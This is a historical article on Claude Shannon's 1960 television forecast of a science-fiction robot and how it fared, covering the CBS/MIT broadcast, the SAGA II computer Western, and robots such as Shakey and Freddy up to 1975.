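# Claude Shannon's forecast of science-fiction robots in "The Thinking Machine", and how it turned out

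## What was "The Thinking Machine", and what did it show?

"The Thinking Machine" was an hour-long television programme that CBS News made with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It aired nationally on the evening of 26 October 1960, as the first in a series called "Tomorrow" about where science was heading. Its subject was computers that had begun to do things people usually call thinking. On the programme, the American mathematician Claude Shannon said he expected something not far from the robot of science fiction to come out of the laboratory within 10 or 15 years.

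Shannon was the most eminent scientist on the programme. His information theory of 1948 gave engineers a way to measure information in bits. He also liked to build machines, including a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, was the viewers' guide. A few months later he became science adviser to President Kennedy. Oliver Selfridge worked at Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defence research centre, on getting computers to recognise patterns such as letters.

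Their field was very young. John McCarthy, a computer scientist, had coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, hoping to unite people from several disciplines who were thinking about "thinking" machines, according to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024). Shannon was one of the four men who proposed the workshop, and Selfridge attended it. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, gave the goal as writing programs that make a computer behave in a way that people would call intelligent in a human being. As they used the term, it did not require a body or an inner life. By 1960 there were programs that could crudely translate between languages, prove mathematical theorems or play checkers, but each could do only one of these tasks.

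### The broadcast

The programme was broadcast on Wednesday 26 October 1960, from 10 to 11 p.m., although many pages date it to 1961 and a few to 1962. The sponsor announced the broadcast in a press release, American Machine & Foundry Company's *Can Machines Really Think?*, and an article in the advertising trade press that December, Sponsor's *AMF airs its diversity on web tv* (1960), gives the same date after the event. The 1961 date comes from MIT's centenary, which the series was meant to mark. MIT still presents the film under that year, and even some of the people who worked on it later remembered it as a 1961 production. The 1962 date appears in Daly (2015), in *Recreating the first computer-generated screenplay*, and may come from a book with the same title as the programme, Pfeiffer (1962), *The thinking machine*, though this is a guess. The year matters because Shannon's 10 to 15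 years are counted from the broadcast, so the forecast window is October 1970 to October 1975.

Ross Reports (1960), a television trade listing, names Thomas H. Wolf as producer of the series. The host, Broadway and film actor David Wayne, played the intelligent layman. In the opening minute of CBS's film he told viewers that the digital computer might prove "of even greater importance than the atomic bomb", and for much of the hour he pressed Wiesner to say whether machines really think. Wiesner left part of the answer to colleagues, who disagreed. Patrick Wall, an MIT biologist, was unconvinced and wanted to know more about human thinking before anyone asked whether machines think.

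American Machine and Foundry made factory machinery and the automatic pinspotters in bowling alleys. Its advertising agency picked the series to reach "thought-leaders", meaning educated, influential and well-off people, and the magazine Sponsor printed ratings to show that it had. Across 24 city markets the programme took 24.6 per cent of the audience, second among the three networks. Two-fifths of viewers were between 40 and 54, and more than a quarter were older. That was a respectable share for an hour of scientists talking about computers, although the next programme in the series, on the cities of 1980, drew 30 per cent.

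Before the film aired, press interest focused on a computer that would write a television Western. *Time* joked that viewers of the new season might think the machine was already at work, and the *Christian Science Monitor*'s previewer, quoted in *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (linttrapofhistory, 2025), thought cynical television owners might say the same. According to *CBS and MIT's 1960 Documentary On AI Is a Gem* (harrymcc, 2019), a post by a *Fast Company* editor on the technology site Slashdot, the film received good reviews at the time but was then almost forgotten.

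### The demonstrations

The film runs for 53 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the MIT Museum's catalogue entry for *The Thinking Machine*, and a good part of it concerns living minds. It covers animal instinct and features psychologists, including Bärbel Inhelder, who studied how children's reasoning develops. Jerome Lettvin of MIT appears with his work on the frog's eye. He and his colleagues had recorded signals from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve and found that some fibres responded strongly to a small dark object, such as a fly, moving across the field of view, but hardly at all to a general change in the light. The eye was sorting what it saw before the brain received anything. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped to give a machine sight, because it showed that a part of perception could be studied as a mechanism, but it was also a warning, because the eye did much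 more than a camera.

One computer on screen learned to tell hand-drawn letters apart. Lawrence Roberts had written such a program for MIT's TX-0 computer, and it was quite possibly the one shown. According to McKenzie (1999), in *TX-0 Computer History*, Roberts started from the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a simple network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The user drew characters with a light pen, a stylus that the computer could follow across its display. Roberts's first version got 60 per cent of the characters right, and after he changed the design it got more than 90 per cent. The task was to distinguish "two or more characters", so the higher figure does not mean that the machine could read.

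Arthur Samuel of IBM contributed his checkers program, the best example then available of a machine that improved with practice. It looked some moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach by adding up weighted features of the board, such as the balance of pieces, and adjusted the weights as it played. Shannon said on the programme that machines now played checkers, in some cases, better than the men who had designed them. This answered, at least for checkers, the common objection that a computer can never outdo its programmer.

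The programme also set a person and a computer program the same puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle is hard because at one point the solver has to bring people back, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. A program can solve it by keeping track of the states it has reached and trying the legal moves from each. Viewers could compare the program with the person and ask whether the two were doing the same thing. Matching answers can't settle that, because different methods can produce the same answer.

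### How the TX-0 wrote a Western

People remember the Western most. Wolf had asked Douglas Ross, the 30-year-old head of a computing group at MIT, whether a computer could write one, and Ross said yes. Ross and Harrison Morse then had about six weeks to produce it. Ross wanted the result to show that "intelligent behavior is rule-obeying behavior", that a computer could do a supposedly creative task, and that there was no black magic in it. He did not think he was putting writers out of work, and he considered the chances of "a transistorized Tolstoy" practically nil.

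The program was SAGA II. Its workings are unusually well documented because Morse's operating notes of 19 October 1960 survive in the same file as the press releases from American Machine & Foundry Company. Ross and Morse fixed the beginning, in which a robber enters a shack and puts down stolen money, and the end, in which the survivor, if there is one, walks out with it and shuts the door. The program generated everything in between, using two men, two guns, two holsters, the money, a table, a door, a window, a bottle and a glass.

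SAGA II had to track where each of these things was at every moment, down to which hand held it. A human author can write "he pours himself a drink", but the program had to spell out each movement. In one surviving script, the robber picks up the bottle with his right hand, puts it on the table, picks up the glass with his right hand, finds it empty, passes it to his left, picks up the bottle again and pours. He passes the glass to his left hand because his right must be free before it can take the bottle.

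When the action could go more than one way, the program reached what Morse called a switch. Sixteen numbers described the state of the scene. One was +10 if the sheriff could see the robber and −10 if he could not; others recorded whether the door was open, whether either man was wounded, or whether a gun was down to its last bullet. Each branch of the switch had its own weights, and for branch $k$ the program calculated

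$$P_k = a_{k,0} + \sum_{j=1}^{16} a_{k,j}\, b_j$$

where $b_j$ is the $j$-th state number, $a_{k,j}$ is the weight that the branch gives to it, and $a_{k,0}$ is a constant. It replaced any negative result with zero, scaled the results into probabilities and used a random number to pick a branch.

Switch 26 decided what happened when the sheriff fired. If he could see the robber, was unhurt and had bullets to spare, the weights were 10 for a hit, 60 for a nick and 10 for a miss, so he nicked the robber three times in four. If the sheriff had been nicked, the weights became 10, 70 and 40, and his chance of missing rose from one in eight to one in three. The last bullet got a large bonus, as it would in a Western, and by the same arithmetic would hit about four times in five. According to Morse's notes, an operator could change the weights to make the sheriff brave or the robber a fine shot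 when drunk. The operator could also repeat a play by starting with the same settings and the same random number.

The program represented drunkenness with a number that Ross called the "inebriation factor". It began at zero and rose by 10 each time the robber drank from the glass and by 20 each time he drank from the bottle. As it rose, sensible actions became slightly less likely and foolish ones slightly more likely. After several drinks, the robber might aim three times before firing, and in some trial runs he sank into a stupor and repeated the same few actions over and over. The two men were otherwise equally good shots, but the sheriff stayed sober until the shooting was over, so he won about three times in four.

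In one surviving run the robber wins regardless. The sheriff appears at the window, waits, goes to the door, waits again and opens it. The robber puts the bottle down, draws, aims, fires and hits the sheriff. He then blows out the barrel of his gun and collects the money. The sheriff wanders through the door to the window, drops his gun, goes to the table and dies. In another run, the robber has killed the sheriff and only needs to leave, but he has been drinking heavily. He picks up the money and puts it down several times, swigging from the bottle in between, before he finds the door.

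CBS filmed three versions with actors: one in which the sheriff wins, one in which the robber wins, and one that goes wrong. In the last, according to Garcia (2017) in *Early Frontiers for Computer Creativity*, the sheriff puts his gun in the robber's holster and then drinks endlessly from the bottle while the robber keeps spinning the cylinder of his revolver. At a 1983 reunion recorded by The Computer Museum (1984), Ross said this version came from a real error, and Morse recalled that the CBS people happened to be in the room when the program fell into the loop and seized on it at once. This version is the most instructive of the three because it shows that SAGA II could track where a holster was but had no information about what it was for beyond what Ross and Morse had written down.

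Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 26th* says that SAGA II had 13,000 lines of code and that the TX-0 had 4,096 words of memory. The memory figure is out of date, since the MIT staff had doubled it to 8,192 words in 1959, as McKenzie records. Each instruction took up one word, so even the larger memory could not hold 13,000 instructions at once. The 13,000 figure seems to go back to Morse, who said at the 1983 reunion that the "13,000 line code was macro generated". A macro is a shorthand that the computer expands into a longer stretch of code, so he may have been counting lines in a printed listing, some of which would take up no memory. Neither his notes of 1960 nor the press releases give a count. Because the figure is one programmer's recollection after 23 years, it is safer not to treat it as the size of the program that ran.

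The TX-0's stage directions described what the characters did with their hands, but the machine could not act them out. Jack Gilford, who played the robber, and his fellow actor did the walking, looking and shooting. The letter-learning program could only name the shapes it took in, and Samuel's program represented the checkerboard as a set of numbers. No machine on the programme combined sight, reasoning and movement. Shannon made much the same point in his closing remarks, where he called the achievements so far "projects aimed at specific mental tasks" and said he hoped to see a more general machine next, with senses and something like a hand.

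## What exactly did Shannon, Wiesner and Selfridge predict?

Of the three, only Shannon gave a number of years for something that people could later check. Just after David Wayne's introduction, a scientist says he confidently expects that "within a matter of 10 or 15 years" something will come out of the laboratories that is "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". This is the wording as broadcast, taken from MIT's transcript of the opening, *CBS's Tomorrow—"The Thinking Machine" (Excerpt)*, which labels the speaker only "Scientist 2".

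The attribution to Shannon comes from a press release that the sponsor, American Machine & Foundry Company, issued before the broadcast. In it, he opens the programme with this same sentence, apart from trivial differences such as "laboratory" for "laboratories", so the publicist, Joe Quinn, was probably working from the film or a script. Quinn was also using the scientists' eminence to promote the programme, so he is unlikely to have credited its most quotable line to the wrong one. On air a sceptic speaks first, so either Quinn had the order slightly wrong or CBS changed it. The attribution is about as firm as it could be without an on-screen caption.

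*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025), a paper on AI systems that use search engines and other tools, reproduces a search for Wiesner's prediction that returned Shannon's sentence under Wiesner's name. Such mix-ups are easy to make when remarks circulate without their context. For example, Boing Boing's *Claude Shannon, Jerome Wiesner and Oliver Selfridge in a 1960s AI documentary* introduced a short clip of the three men as a compilation of 1960s interviews, without mentioning CBS or the programme's name.

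### The three-part machine

Near the end of the hour, Shannon described the machine he had in mind, in a passage that Quinn's release quotes at length. He wanted to see "a more general computing system" that could learn by experience and reason inductively and deductively. He said it would probably have three main parts. Sense organs, like the human eye or ear, would let it notice events around it. A "large, general-purpose flexible computer" would learn from experience, form concepts and do logic. Output devices, like the human hand, would let it act on its conclusions. He said that work was under way in all these areas at once and progressing rapidly. He then repeated his forecast, this time using the words "not too far short from".

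CBS evidently kept the passage in the film after the release went out. Video Highlight's *The History of Artificial Intelligence [Documentary]*, a machine-made summary of a compilation that begins with the CBS film, has the same three parts in the same order. It credits them to a "Dr. Weizenbaum", presumably Joseph Weizenbaum, whose conversation program ELIZA appears in a later film in the compilation. The summary's names are plainly unreliable, because it also credits an opinion very like Selfridge's to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for arguing the opposite.

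Shannon described his aims in similar terms elsewhere. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of a biography of him, quotes a later *Vogue* profile in which he gave three goals for his robot work: to give computers better knowledge of the world through senses, to find better ways for them to tell people what they know, and to get them to act on the real world. The first and third goals match the machine's senses and hand. Together with Quinn's release, they leave little doubt that the three-part machine was Shannon's.

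Shannon's list of parts makes the forecast possible to check, since "the robot of science fiction" could mean almost anything. People could check whether a machine built in 1970 had a camera or microphone, an arm, and a program connecting them that could learn and reason. The program is by far the hardest part to supply. Shannon did not ask for legs or speech, and he set no standard of performance, so a machine that needed an hour to pick up a block could still have had all three parts.

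### Two readings and a deadline

Whether Shannon's forecast came true in time could depend on how one reads it. On the loose reading, he expected a laboratory machine that joins the three parts and works to some degree. On the strict reading, he expected a machine with roughly the general abilities of a robot in fiction. For example, Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, drives a car, makes dresses and bourbon to order and holds a conversation, all without being reprogrammed between tasks.

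Shannon's hedges support the loose reading. He spoke of "something", placed it in a laboratory rather than a home or a shop, and said only that it would not be too far from the fictional robot. He had also just listed the machine's parts.

On the other hand, he described himself as an avid reader of science fiction in a letter quoted in *The Man-Machines*, and Time's *Bright Spectrum* also mentions this. He can't have thought that the robots in those stories were arms bolted to a bench. Viewers who remembered only his opening line also wouldn't have had the list of parts to guide them. The loose reading fits his words better, but much of the audience probably took them in the strict sense.

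Even the loose reading doesn't settle whether some machines qualify. A machine with a camera, an arm and a program that could plan but not learn would meet most of Shannon's description, but not the requirement to learn, which he stated twice.

The forecast window is the period in which a forecast says an event will happen. Because Shannon said "within", a success before his window opened would also count, and the fair date for judging him is the window's end, October 1975. He gave no odds. Since he confidently expected success, he presumably thought it much more likely than not, but his wording is no more exact than that.

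### Wiesner, Selfridge and a sceptic

People remember Wiesner saying that he did not know whether machines think, but that in four or five years he might say they do. Quinn's release does not include this remark. If people remember it correctly, the period he gave ended in 1964 or 1965. But he said only that his own opinion might change, so he was not wrong if it didn't. The remark is better evidence that a well-informed engineer found the question unsettled than that he expected anything definite from machines. Reading it as a forecast that machines would think by 1965 would badly overstate it.

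In the release, Selfridge said he was "convinced that machines can and will think in our lifetime". He was 34, so this meant by about the end of the century, perhaps later. He admitted that machines could not yet write good poetry or lasting music, but he saw nothing to prevent it "in the long run". He also said he was not worried about his daughter marrying a computer, and he doubted that people would ever find it hard to tell a man from a robot.

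The usual summary of Selfridge's view, that machines would think but would not behave like people, is therefore fair. Video Highlight's summary attributes much the same view to Dreyfus, along with the claim that computers would do things that people regard as thinking. It is hard to say what would have proved Selfridge wrong. If thinking means doing what would count as thinking in a person, the programs that proved theorems in 1960 had arguably begun to think already, which left little to predict. If it means passing for a person, he did not expect it. He seems to have meant something in between, but he doesn't specify what in his quoted remarks. Poetry and music would make better tests, but he gave no date for them.

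The scientist who speaks before Shannon in the opening, called "Scientist 1" in MIT's transcript, had a different test. He would not agree that machines think until he saw one "producing genuinely new things". He is probably the biologist Patrick Wall, who asks in the release whether these machines can produce anything new, though the wording differs enough to leave some doubt. Wall complained that he did not yet see "any possibility of them stepping over man-made rules". As the "yet" indicates, he was unconvinced but did not predict that machines would never think.

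Shannon and his colleague Edward Moore had already built a machine that makes Wall's objection harder to apply. It played Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Shannon described the machine in *Computers and Automata* (1953). A network of electrical resistors represented the board, with one player's pieces as positive charges and the other's as negative. The machine moved at a particular saddle point of the resulting field, where the voltage is highest in one direction and lowest in another. When it moved first, it won about 70 per cent of its games against people. It often surprised its designers with odd-looking moves that analysis showed to be sound.

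Nobody had chosen the machine's moves in advance, and its builders had not foreseen them. But the moves all followed from a rule that Shannon and Moore had built into it, and Wall could have replied that this was his point. The two sides could agree on everything the machine did and still disagree about whether it had produced anything new.

Shannon had anticipated this kind of argument. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quotes him as saying that machines would force people either to accept that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their definition of thinking. In the same article, Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computation laboratory, says that computers "can't think any more than a stone".

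### What Shannon's confidence rested on

Shannon had been optimistic about particular tasks for a decade. According to an earlier *Time* article, also called *The Thinking Machine*, he thought a computer could do three separate things that didn't require a body: beat all but the greatest masters at chess, orchestrate a melody and make simple logical deductions.

His maze-solving mouse, Theseus, came closer to a robot. According to *The Man-Machines*, it was a three-inch piece of wood with copper whiskers and three wheels, and a magnet beneath the maze floor pulled it along. Most of the machinery was under the floor, and Shannon liked to point out that the maze was really solving the mouse. When the whiskers touched a wall, a bank of 75 telephone relays made the mouse try another direction. The relays stored the directions that worked, so on a second run the mouse reached its metal cheese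 without repeating its errors.

Theseus had, in miniature, something like all three parts of the machine Shannon described on television: a sense of touch, a memory that learned and a way of moving. Having built it, he might understandably have expected a much better one in 15 years. But its relays could only solve mazes. When Shannon took Theseus to a scientific conference in 1951, someone noted that if the cheese were gone, the mouse would go on looking for it. Shannon later called Theseus a demonstration that a machine can solve a problem by trial and error and remember the answer. Such a demonstration can show that something is possible, but it gives very little idea of how long the full-sized version will take.

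Shannon was far more careful in print. *Computers and Automata* is enthusiastic and already treats coordinating senses and manipulating devices as one of the most exciting uses for computers. But it also lists many ways the brain differed from any machine of the day. The brain had about ten billion neurons, a million times the number of comparable elements in the largest computers. It kept working for decades, although its parts were probably no more reliable than a computer's. It also organised itself, whereas one wrong connection could upset a computer.

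Shannon wrote that artificial senses seemed "pathetic by comparison" with the eye and ear. As examples of the best, he gave a machine that read type and another, Audrey, that recognised the spoken digits. Two human arms and hands can move in about sixty independent ways, while MIT's computer-controlled milling machine could move its work in three. Most computers had no real contact with the physical world.

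Shannon was just as frank about learning. Engineers had built many game-playing machines that looked up their moves or followed an exact formula, and a few that used rough general principles. But machines that improved with experience reminded him of Mark Twain's remark that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does anything about it. The British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes was more pessimistic in the article printed just before Shannon's in the same journal. He thought that a program that could learn whatever a teacher chose would need "some entirely new ideas", and that progress for the moment "appears to be held up".

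Three years later Shannon and John McCarthy edited *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers on the theory of such machines. In the preface, they discussed the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people questioning it in writing can't tell it from a human. Shannon knew Turing and had visited him in Manchester that October, as *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts. He and McCarthy wrote that no existing machine could "even make a start" on passing the test. They mentioned Turing's guess that computers would pass it within a few decades, but only as his speculation.

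The preface is consistent with the broadcast. A robot could see a cup and pick it up without holding a conversation, and Shannon never promised on television that his machine would pass Turing's test. He also had some grounds for thinking that the field had progressed since 1953. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was the kind of learning game-player whose absence he had joked about, and the letter-learning program in the film was a small step towards better artificial senses.

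Shannon's tone in the film is still strikingly different from his tone in 1953, when he was writing for engineers. In 1953 he listed five kinds of difference between brains and computers, and warned that the gap in size alone made "extrapolation of function next to meaningless". That gap was still enormous in 1960. Lincoln Laboratory's large TX-2 computer, which the film showed, had about 2.5 million units of memory. Even if each unit is generously counted as equal to a neuron, the brain had 4,000 times as many. In the remarks that Quinn quoted, Shannon left out the warning and gave viewers a date and one reason for it, the rapid progress on every front.

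## Had any laboratory built such a robot by 1975?

By October 1975 no laboratory had built a robot like those in fiction. Several had machines with some of the three parts on Shannon's list, and a few had crudely combined all three. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on from 1966 to 1972, was the best of these machines at reasoning about its own actions.

### Shakey and its painted rooms

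Charles Rosen, who started the project, wanted to combine vision, reasoning, planning, learning and language in one machine. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written partly by two of the robot's builders, describes the result as a rack of electronics on wheels with sensors on top. A television camera and an optical rangefinder sat on a movable head, and wire "cat whiskers" stopped the motors on contact with an object. The computer was far too big for Shakey to carry, so the two communicated by radio.

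These senses were poor. The camera's picture had 240 lines and 16 shades of grey. The rangefinder worked from 3 to 30 feet with an error of about 10 per cent, so at 30 feet it could be off by 3 feet.

Shakey had no arm, one of the three parts Shannon had asked for, so it moved things by driving into them. In a 1966 plan reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), the group called the mechanics of limbs and delicate grasping irrelevant to its purpose, because programming even a very simple vehicle would be hard enough.

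The group also made the surroundings easy for Shakey to see. It lived in half a dozen rooms containing large boxes and wedges. Each surface was plain red, grey or white, so that neighbouring faces contrasted. The group had first used black instead of red, but black surfaces returned too little light to the rangefinder. Overhead lights almost eliminated shadows, the floor tiles had no visible markings, and a dark baseboard showed where the walls began. Even so, the researchers described their first step towards general vision as "very small indeed".

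### The box on the platform

In Shakey's best-known task, from 1969, an experimenter typed an instruction in simple English to push a box off a low platform. Shakey could not reach the box from the floor or climb the platform's edge, but there was a ramp elsewhere in the room.

One program translated the English into a statement of formal logic, and another tried to prove that the desired situation could exist. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, explained the method with a simpler problem, in which a robot at position A has to close a window W at position B. The program has general rules, or axioms, about what each action does. One of them is

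$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall s\,\big[\mathrm{At}(x,s)\rightarrow \mathrm{At}(y,\mathrm{go}(x,y,s))\big]$$

It means that if the robot is at $x$ in state $s$, then it will be at $y$ in the state that results from going from $x$ to $y$. The program then tries to prove that there is some state in which the window is closed. The proof has to construct such a state, and here it constructs

$$\mathrm{shut}(W,\mathrm{go}(A,B,S_0))$$

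where $S_0$ is the starting state. Read from the inside out, this is a plan: go from A to B, then shut the window.

For the platform task, the experimenters had entered some general axioms about how a ramp could raise the robot from the floor to the platform, but not the steps for this box and this room. The program worked out that Shakey should find the ramp, push it against the platform, roll up it and push the box off. This is the impressive part of the demonstration, because the program applied a general principle about a tool to a particular case.

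The computer turned the plan into motor commands and sent them one after another, without taking new pictures to check that each step had worked. If the wheels slipped while Shakey was pushing the ramp, the next commands would still send it to where the ramp should have been. Rosen (1970) wrote in *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* that the robot "quite often fails" at the task. He blamed wheel slippage, clumsy pushing and errors in the recorded positions of objects, but gave no success rate.

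### What STRIPS added

The ramp task came before STRIPS, the famous planning program that people often credit for it. STRIPS was part of Shakey's rebuilt system of 1971, and its designers were trying to avoid what researchers call the frame problem. The window example also illustrates this problem. The proof needs an extra axiom stating that an open window stays open while the robot moves, even though this is obvious to a person. With 10 actions and 20 properties of the room, a programmer might have to supply up to 200 such statements.

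STRIPS described each action with three lists: what must be true beforehand, what stops being true, and what becomes true. To go through a door, for example, Shakey had to be next to it and the door had to be clear. Afterwards the program deleted the record that Shakey was in the old room and added that it was in the new one. The program assumed that nothing else had changed, so nobody had to write axioms stating what each action left unchanged. To find a plan, STRIPS compared the goal with the current state, chose an action that would reduce the difference, and then treated that action's requirements as new goals.

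A companion program, PLANEX, checked the results as Shakey acted. In one experiment, the researchers told Shakey to block a doorway with a particular box. The plan had five steps: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through it, and push the box into place. The researchers then put an unexpected box in front of the second door. The vision program located the obstacle and added it to the computer's model of the rooms as BOX3. PLANEX found that the same general plan would work with a different door, so Shakey used that door instead.

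Next, the researchers asked Shakey to clear the door that BOX3 was blocking. STRIPS had saved its first plan with blanks in place of the particular rooms and doors, and it reused four of the five steps. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described this as a powerful form of learning, since it could shorten planning for similar tasks. Reusing plans this way meets part of Shannon's requirement that the machine learn from experience. However, Shakey could only learn new combinations of actions that its programmers had already written, and its entire model of the world consisted of 170 logical statements.

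Shakey was also very slow. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on a very good day it could make and carry out a plan "over a period of hours", although *Life* magazine had described a brisk machine in 1970. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, guessed that Shakey had probably travelled less than a kilometre in total. The project ended in 1972 when its funding ran out. Kuipers and colleagues acknowledge that Shakey never did what its builders had first hoped, although some of its methods lasted. Route-finding programs still use descendants of A*, a method the group invented for Shakey to find the shortest path.

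### Robots with hands

Other laboratories started with the hand. Shannon supervised one of the earliest attempts, by Heinrich Ernst at MIT. In 1961 Ernst connected a mechanical arm to the TX-0, the computer that had written the Western. The arm had touch sensors and simple light sensors in its fingers. According to Raphael, the hardest thing it could do was grope about on a table and pick up whatever it bumped into.

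MIT and Stanford University then added cameras. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, recalled that the systems of the 1960s were unreliable and took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black tabletop. But by the end of 1970, MIT's system could look at a simple structure of blocks and build a copy from spare ones. Stanford's arm solved a puzzle with four coloured cubes in 1971, and a few years later it assembled a car's water pump using vision and touch.

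Freddy, at the University of Edinburgh, was perhaps the closest match to Shannon's description. By 1973 it could separate the parts of a wooden toy car from a heap, recognise them with an overhead camera and put the car together by feel. Its builders reported that a new task took an hour or two of showing it the parts and a day or two of programming the assembly. Freddy learned to recognise the parts from being shown them, but people still had to work out how to fit them together.

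WABOT-1, which Ichiro Kato's group at Waseda University in Tokyo completed in 1973, looked most like a robot from a film. It had two legs, two hands with touch sensors, and artificial eyes and ears, and it could hold simple conversations in Japanese. It could walk and carry things, but each step took roughly 45 seconds.

Meanwhile, factories were already using robots that needed very little intelligence. The first Unimate, a programmable arm, began operating at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, where it handled hot metal castings. These robots repeated movements a person had taught them. Raphael noted that industrial robots had considerable strength and dexterity but almost no perception or ability to solve problems. Shakey was nearly the reverse, and Raphael's group had just begun trying to combine the two.

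| Machine | Senses | Learning and reasoning | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, 1969–72 | Camera, rangefinder, touch | Made plans and reused them | None; pushed objects |
| MIT and Stanford arms, about 1970–74 | Camera; touch at Stanford | Solved set problems; little learning | Arm and gripper |
| Freddy, 1973 | Camera, touch | Learned to recognise parts; people programmed the assembly | Arm and gripper |
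| WABOT-1, 1973 | Eyes, ears, touch | Simple conversation; little planning | Two hands |
| Unimate, from 1961 | Almost none | Repeated taught movements | Arm and gripper |

If a crude laboratory machine counts, Shannon was right, but only just. Freddy had all three parts by 1973, two years before the deadline. A stricter judge could object that Shannon had asked for a machine that learns, forms concepts and reasons logically. Shakey reasoned better than Freddy but had no hand, and nobody had combined the best parts of both in one machine.

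On the strict reading, Shannon was wrong, because none of these robots had anything like the general abilities of a robot in fiction. Shakey could not have operated in an ordinary office full of chairs, shadows and patterned carpet, and Freddy needed days of preparation before it could assemble a different toy.

### Lighthill and the "mirage"

James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge who worked outside artificial intelligence, reached a similar verdict at the time. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him to survey the field. He finished his report in 1972, and the council published it the next year with several replies.

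Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw value in the first two but thought robot building had failed to connect them. Much of his case rested on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among 10 actions at each step, it has 100 possible two-step plans but 10 billion ten-step plans. Programs that worked well with a few toy blocks might therefore be hopeless in a more complex world. When programs did succeed, he thought it was largely because people had given them a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject.

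Shakey's builders had already reported some of the same difficulties. Rosen wrote that theorem proving produced a large tree of possibilities to search, and that even simple tasks took "an inordinate amount of computation". But he saw no insurmountable obstacle to making the tasks more complex until the system became practical. STRIPS was partly an attempt to do this, and it did reduce the search. Still, its showpiece plans had only about five steps, so they were weak evidence that the method would work on long ones.

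In May 1973 Lighthill defended his view in a debate at the Royal Institution in London, which the BBC televised that summer. The motion was that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Donald Michie, whose laboratory had built Freddy, showed film of it at work and defended such robots as a way to learn how seeing, planning and handling fit together. John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, rejected Lighthill's division of the field, arguing that artificial intelligence was a science in its own right, the study of how to solve problems and achieve goals, and not a bridge between two others. In a later review he wrote that Lighthill had missed his target, though he also thought the field's research had serious deficiencies.

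Michie and McCarthy had good reasons to continue the research, but not to expect a general-purpose robot soon. Lighthill was right that nobody was close to building one. The word "mirage" also suggests that nobody ever would build one, however long they tried, and a few years of slow progress could not establish that.

### Why the robot did not come

The main obstacle was software, because nobody could write a program that let a robot see a cluttered room and act sensibly in it. Factory arms were already strong and precise enough for plenty of manual work.

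Researchers had expected this to be easier than it was, partly because computers did so well at things people find hard. A person has to concentrate to do long division or play chess well, but can walk across a room and pick up a cup while thinking about something else. Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years finding food and escaping predators, so the brain has an enormous amount of machinery for perception and movement. Arithmetic is a recent skill that the brain performs very inefficiently, so comparing people with computers at arithmetic made the computers look much more powerful than they were.

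Moravec tried to estimate how much more powerful they needed to be. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well. In a later essay, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he reckoned that it watches about a million small regions of the image and checks each one for an edge or a movement about 10 times a second. A good program needs at least 100 instructions for each check, which gives

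$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so he put the whole brain at roughly 100 million MIPS. The computers that robot researchers could readily use in the 1970s managed about 1 MIPS. On these figures they were a thousand times too slow to match the retina and a hundred million times too slow to match the brain.

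The figure for the brain is much less certain than the one for the retina, because it depends on the assumption that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation". Some useful skills also need far less computing power than that. In 1995 the Navlab V vehicle drove itself for more than 95 per cent of a journey across the United States with a 25-MIPS laptop. Following a road is a narrow task, but this suggests that robots of the 1970s lacked good programs as well as fast computers.

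Moravec's own Stanford Cart shows how much the slow computers mattered. The Cart was a wheeled platform with a television camera, and he programmed it to work out the positions of obstacles from several pictures. It moved about a metre at a time, then stopped for 10 to 15 minutes while the computer analysed the pictures. In 1979, four years after Shannon's deadline, it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

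A faster computer alone would not have given the Cart knowledge of what a chair was for. Shakey's designers repeatedly had to supply facts that no person would think to mention. For example, Rosen noted that a doorway appears to a camera only as a dark rectangle on a wall. To identify it, the program needed the usual dimensions of a door and the fact that doorways reach the floor. The SRI group could write down enough such facts for a few rooms of painted boxes, but nobody knew how to do it for a kitchen, or how to get a machine to learn them on its own.

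Money might have helped with speed, but probably not enough. According to Moravec, supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour, to do a driving job worth perhaps $10. Moravec understood why earlier forecasts had failed, but his own were not reliable either. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected human-sized robots that could dust and take out the garbage by 2010, and they did not arrive by then.

Companies have since begun using humanoid robots for paid work, at first in narrow jobs. In 2024 Agility Robotics' Digit, which walks on two legs, began moving plastic bins commercially at a warehouse near Atlanta. In October 2025 the company 1X started taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have a remote human operator guide it through chores it had not yet learned. A robot that can walk around a home and handle ordinary objects is far more capable than any built within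 Shannon's forecast period, but if it needs a person to take over unfamiliar tasks, it would still fall short of the strict reading of his forecast.

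## Did machines come to think, and what did experts expect by the 1970s?

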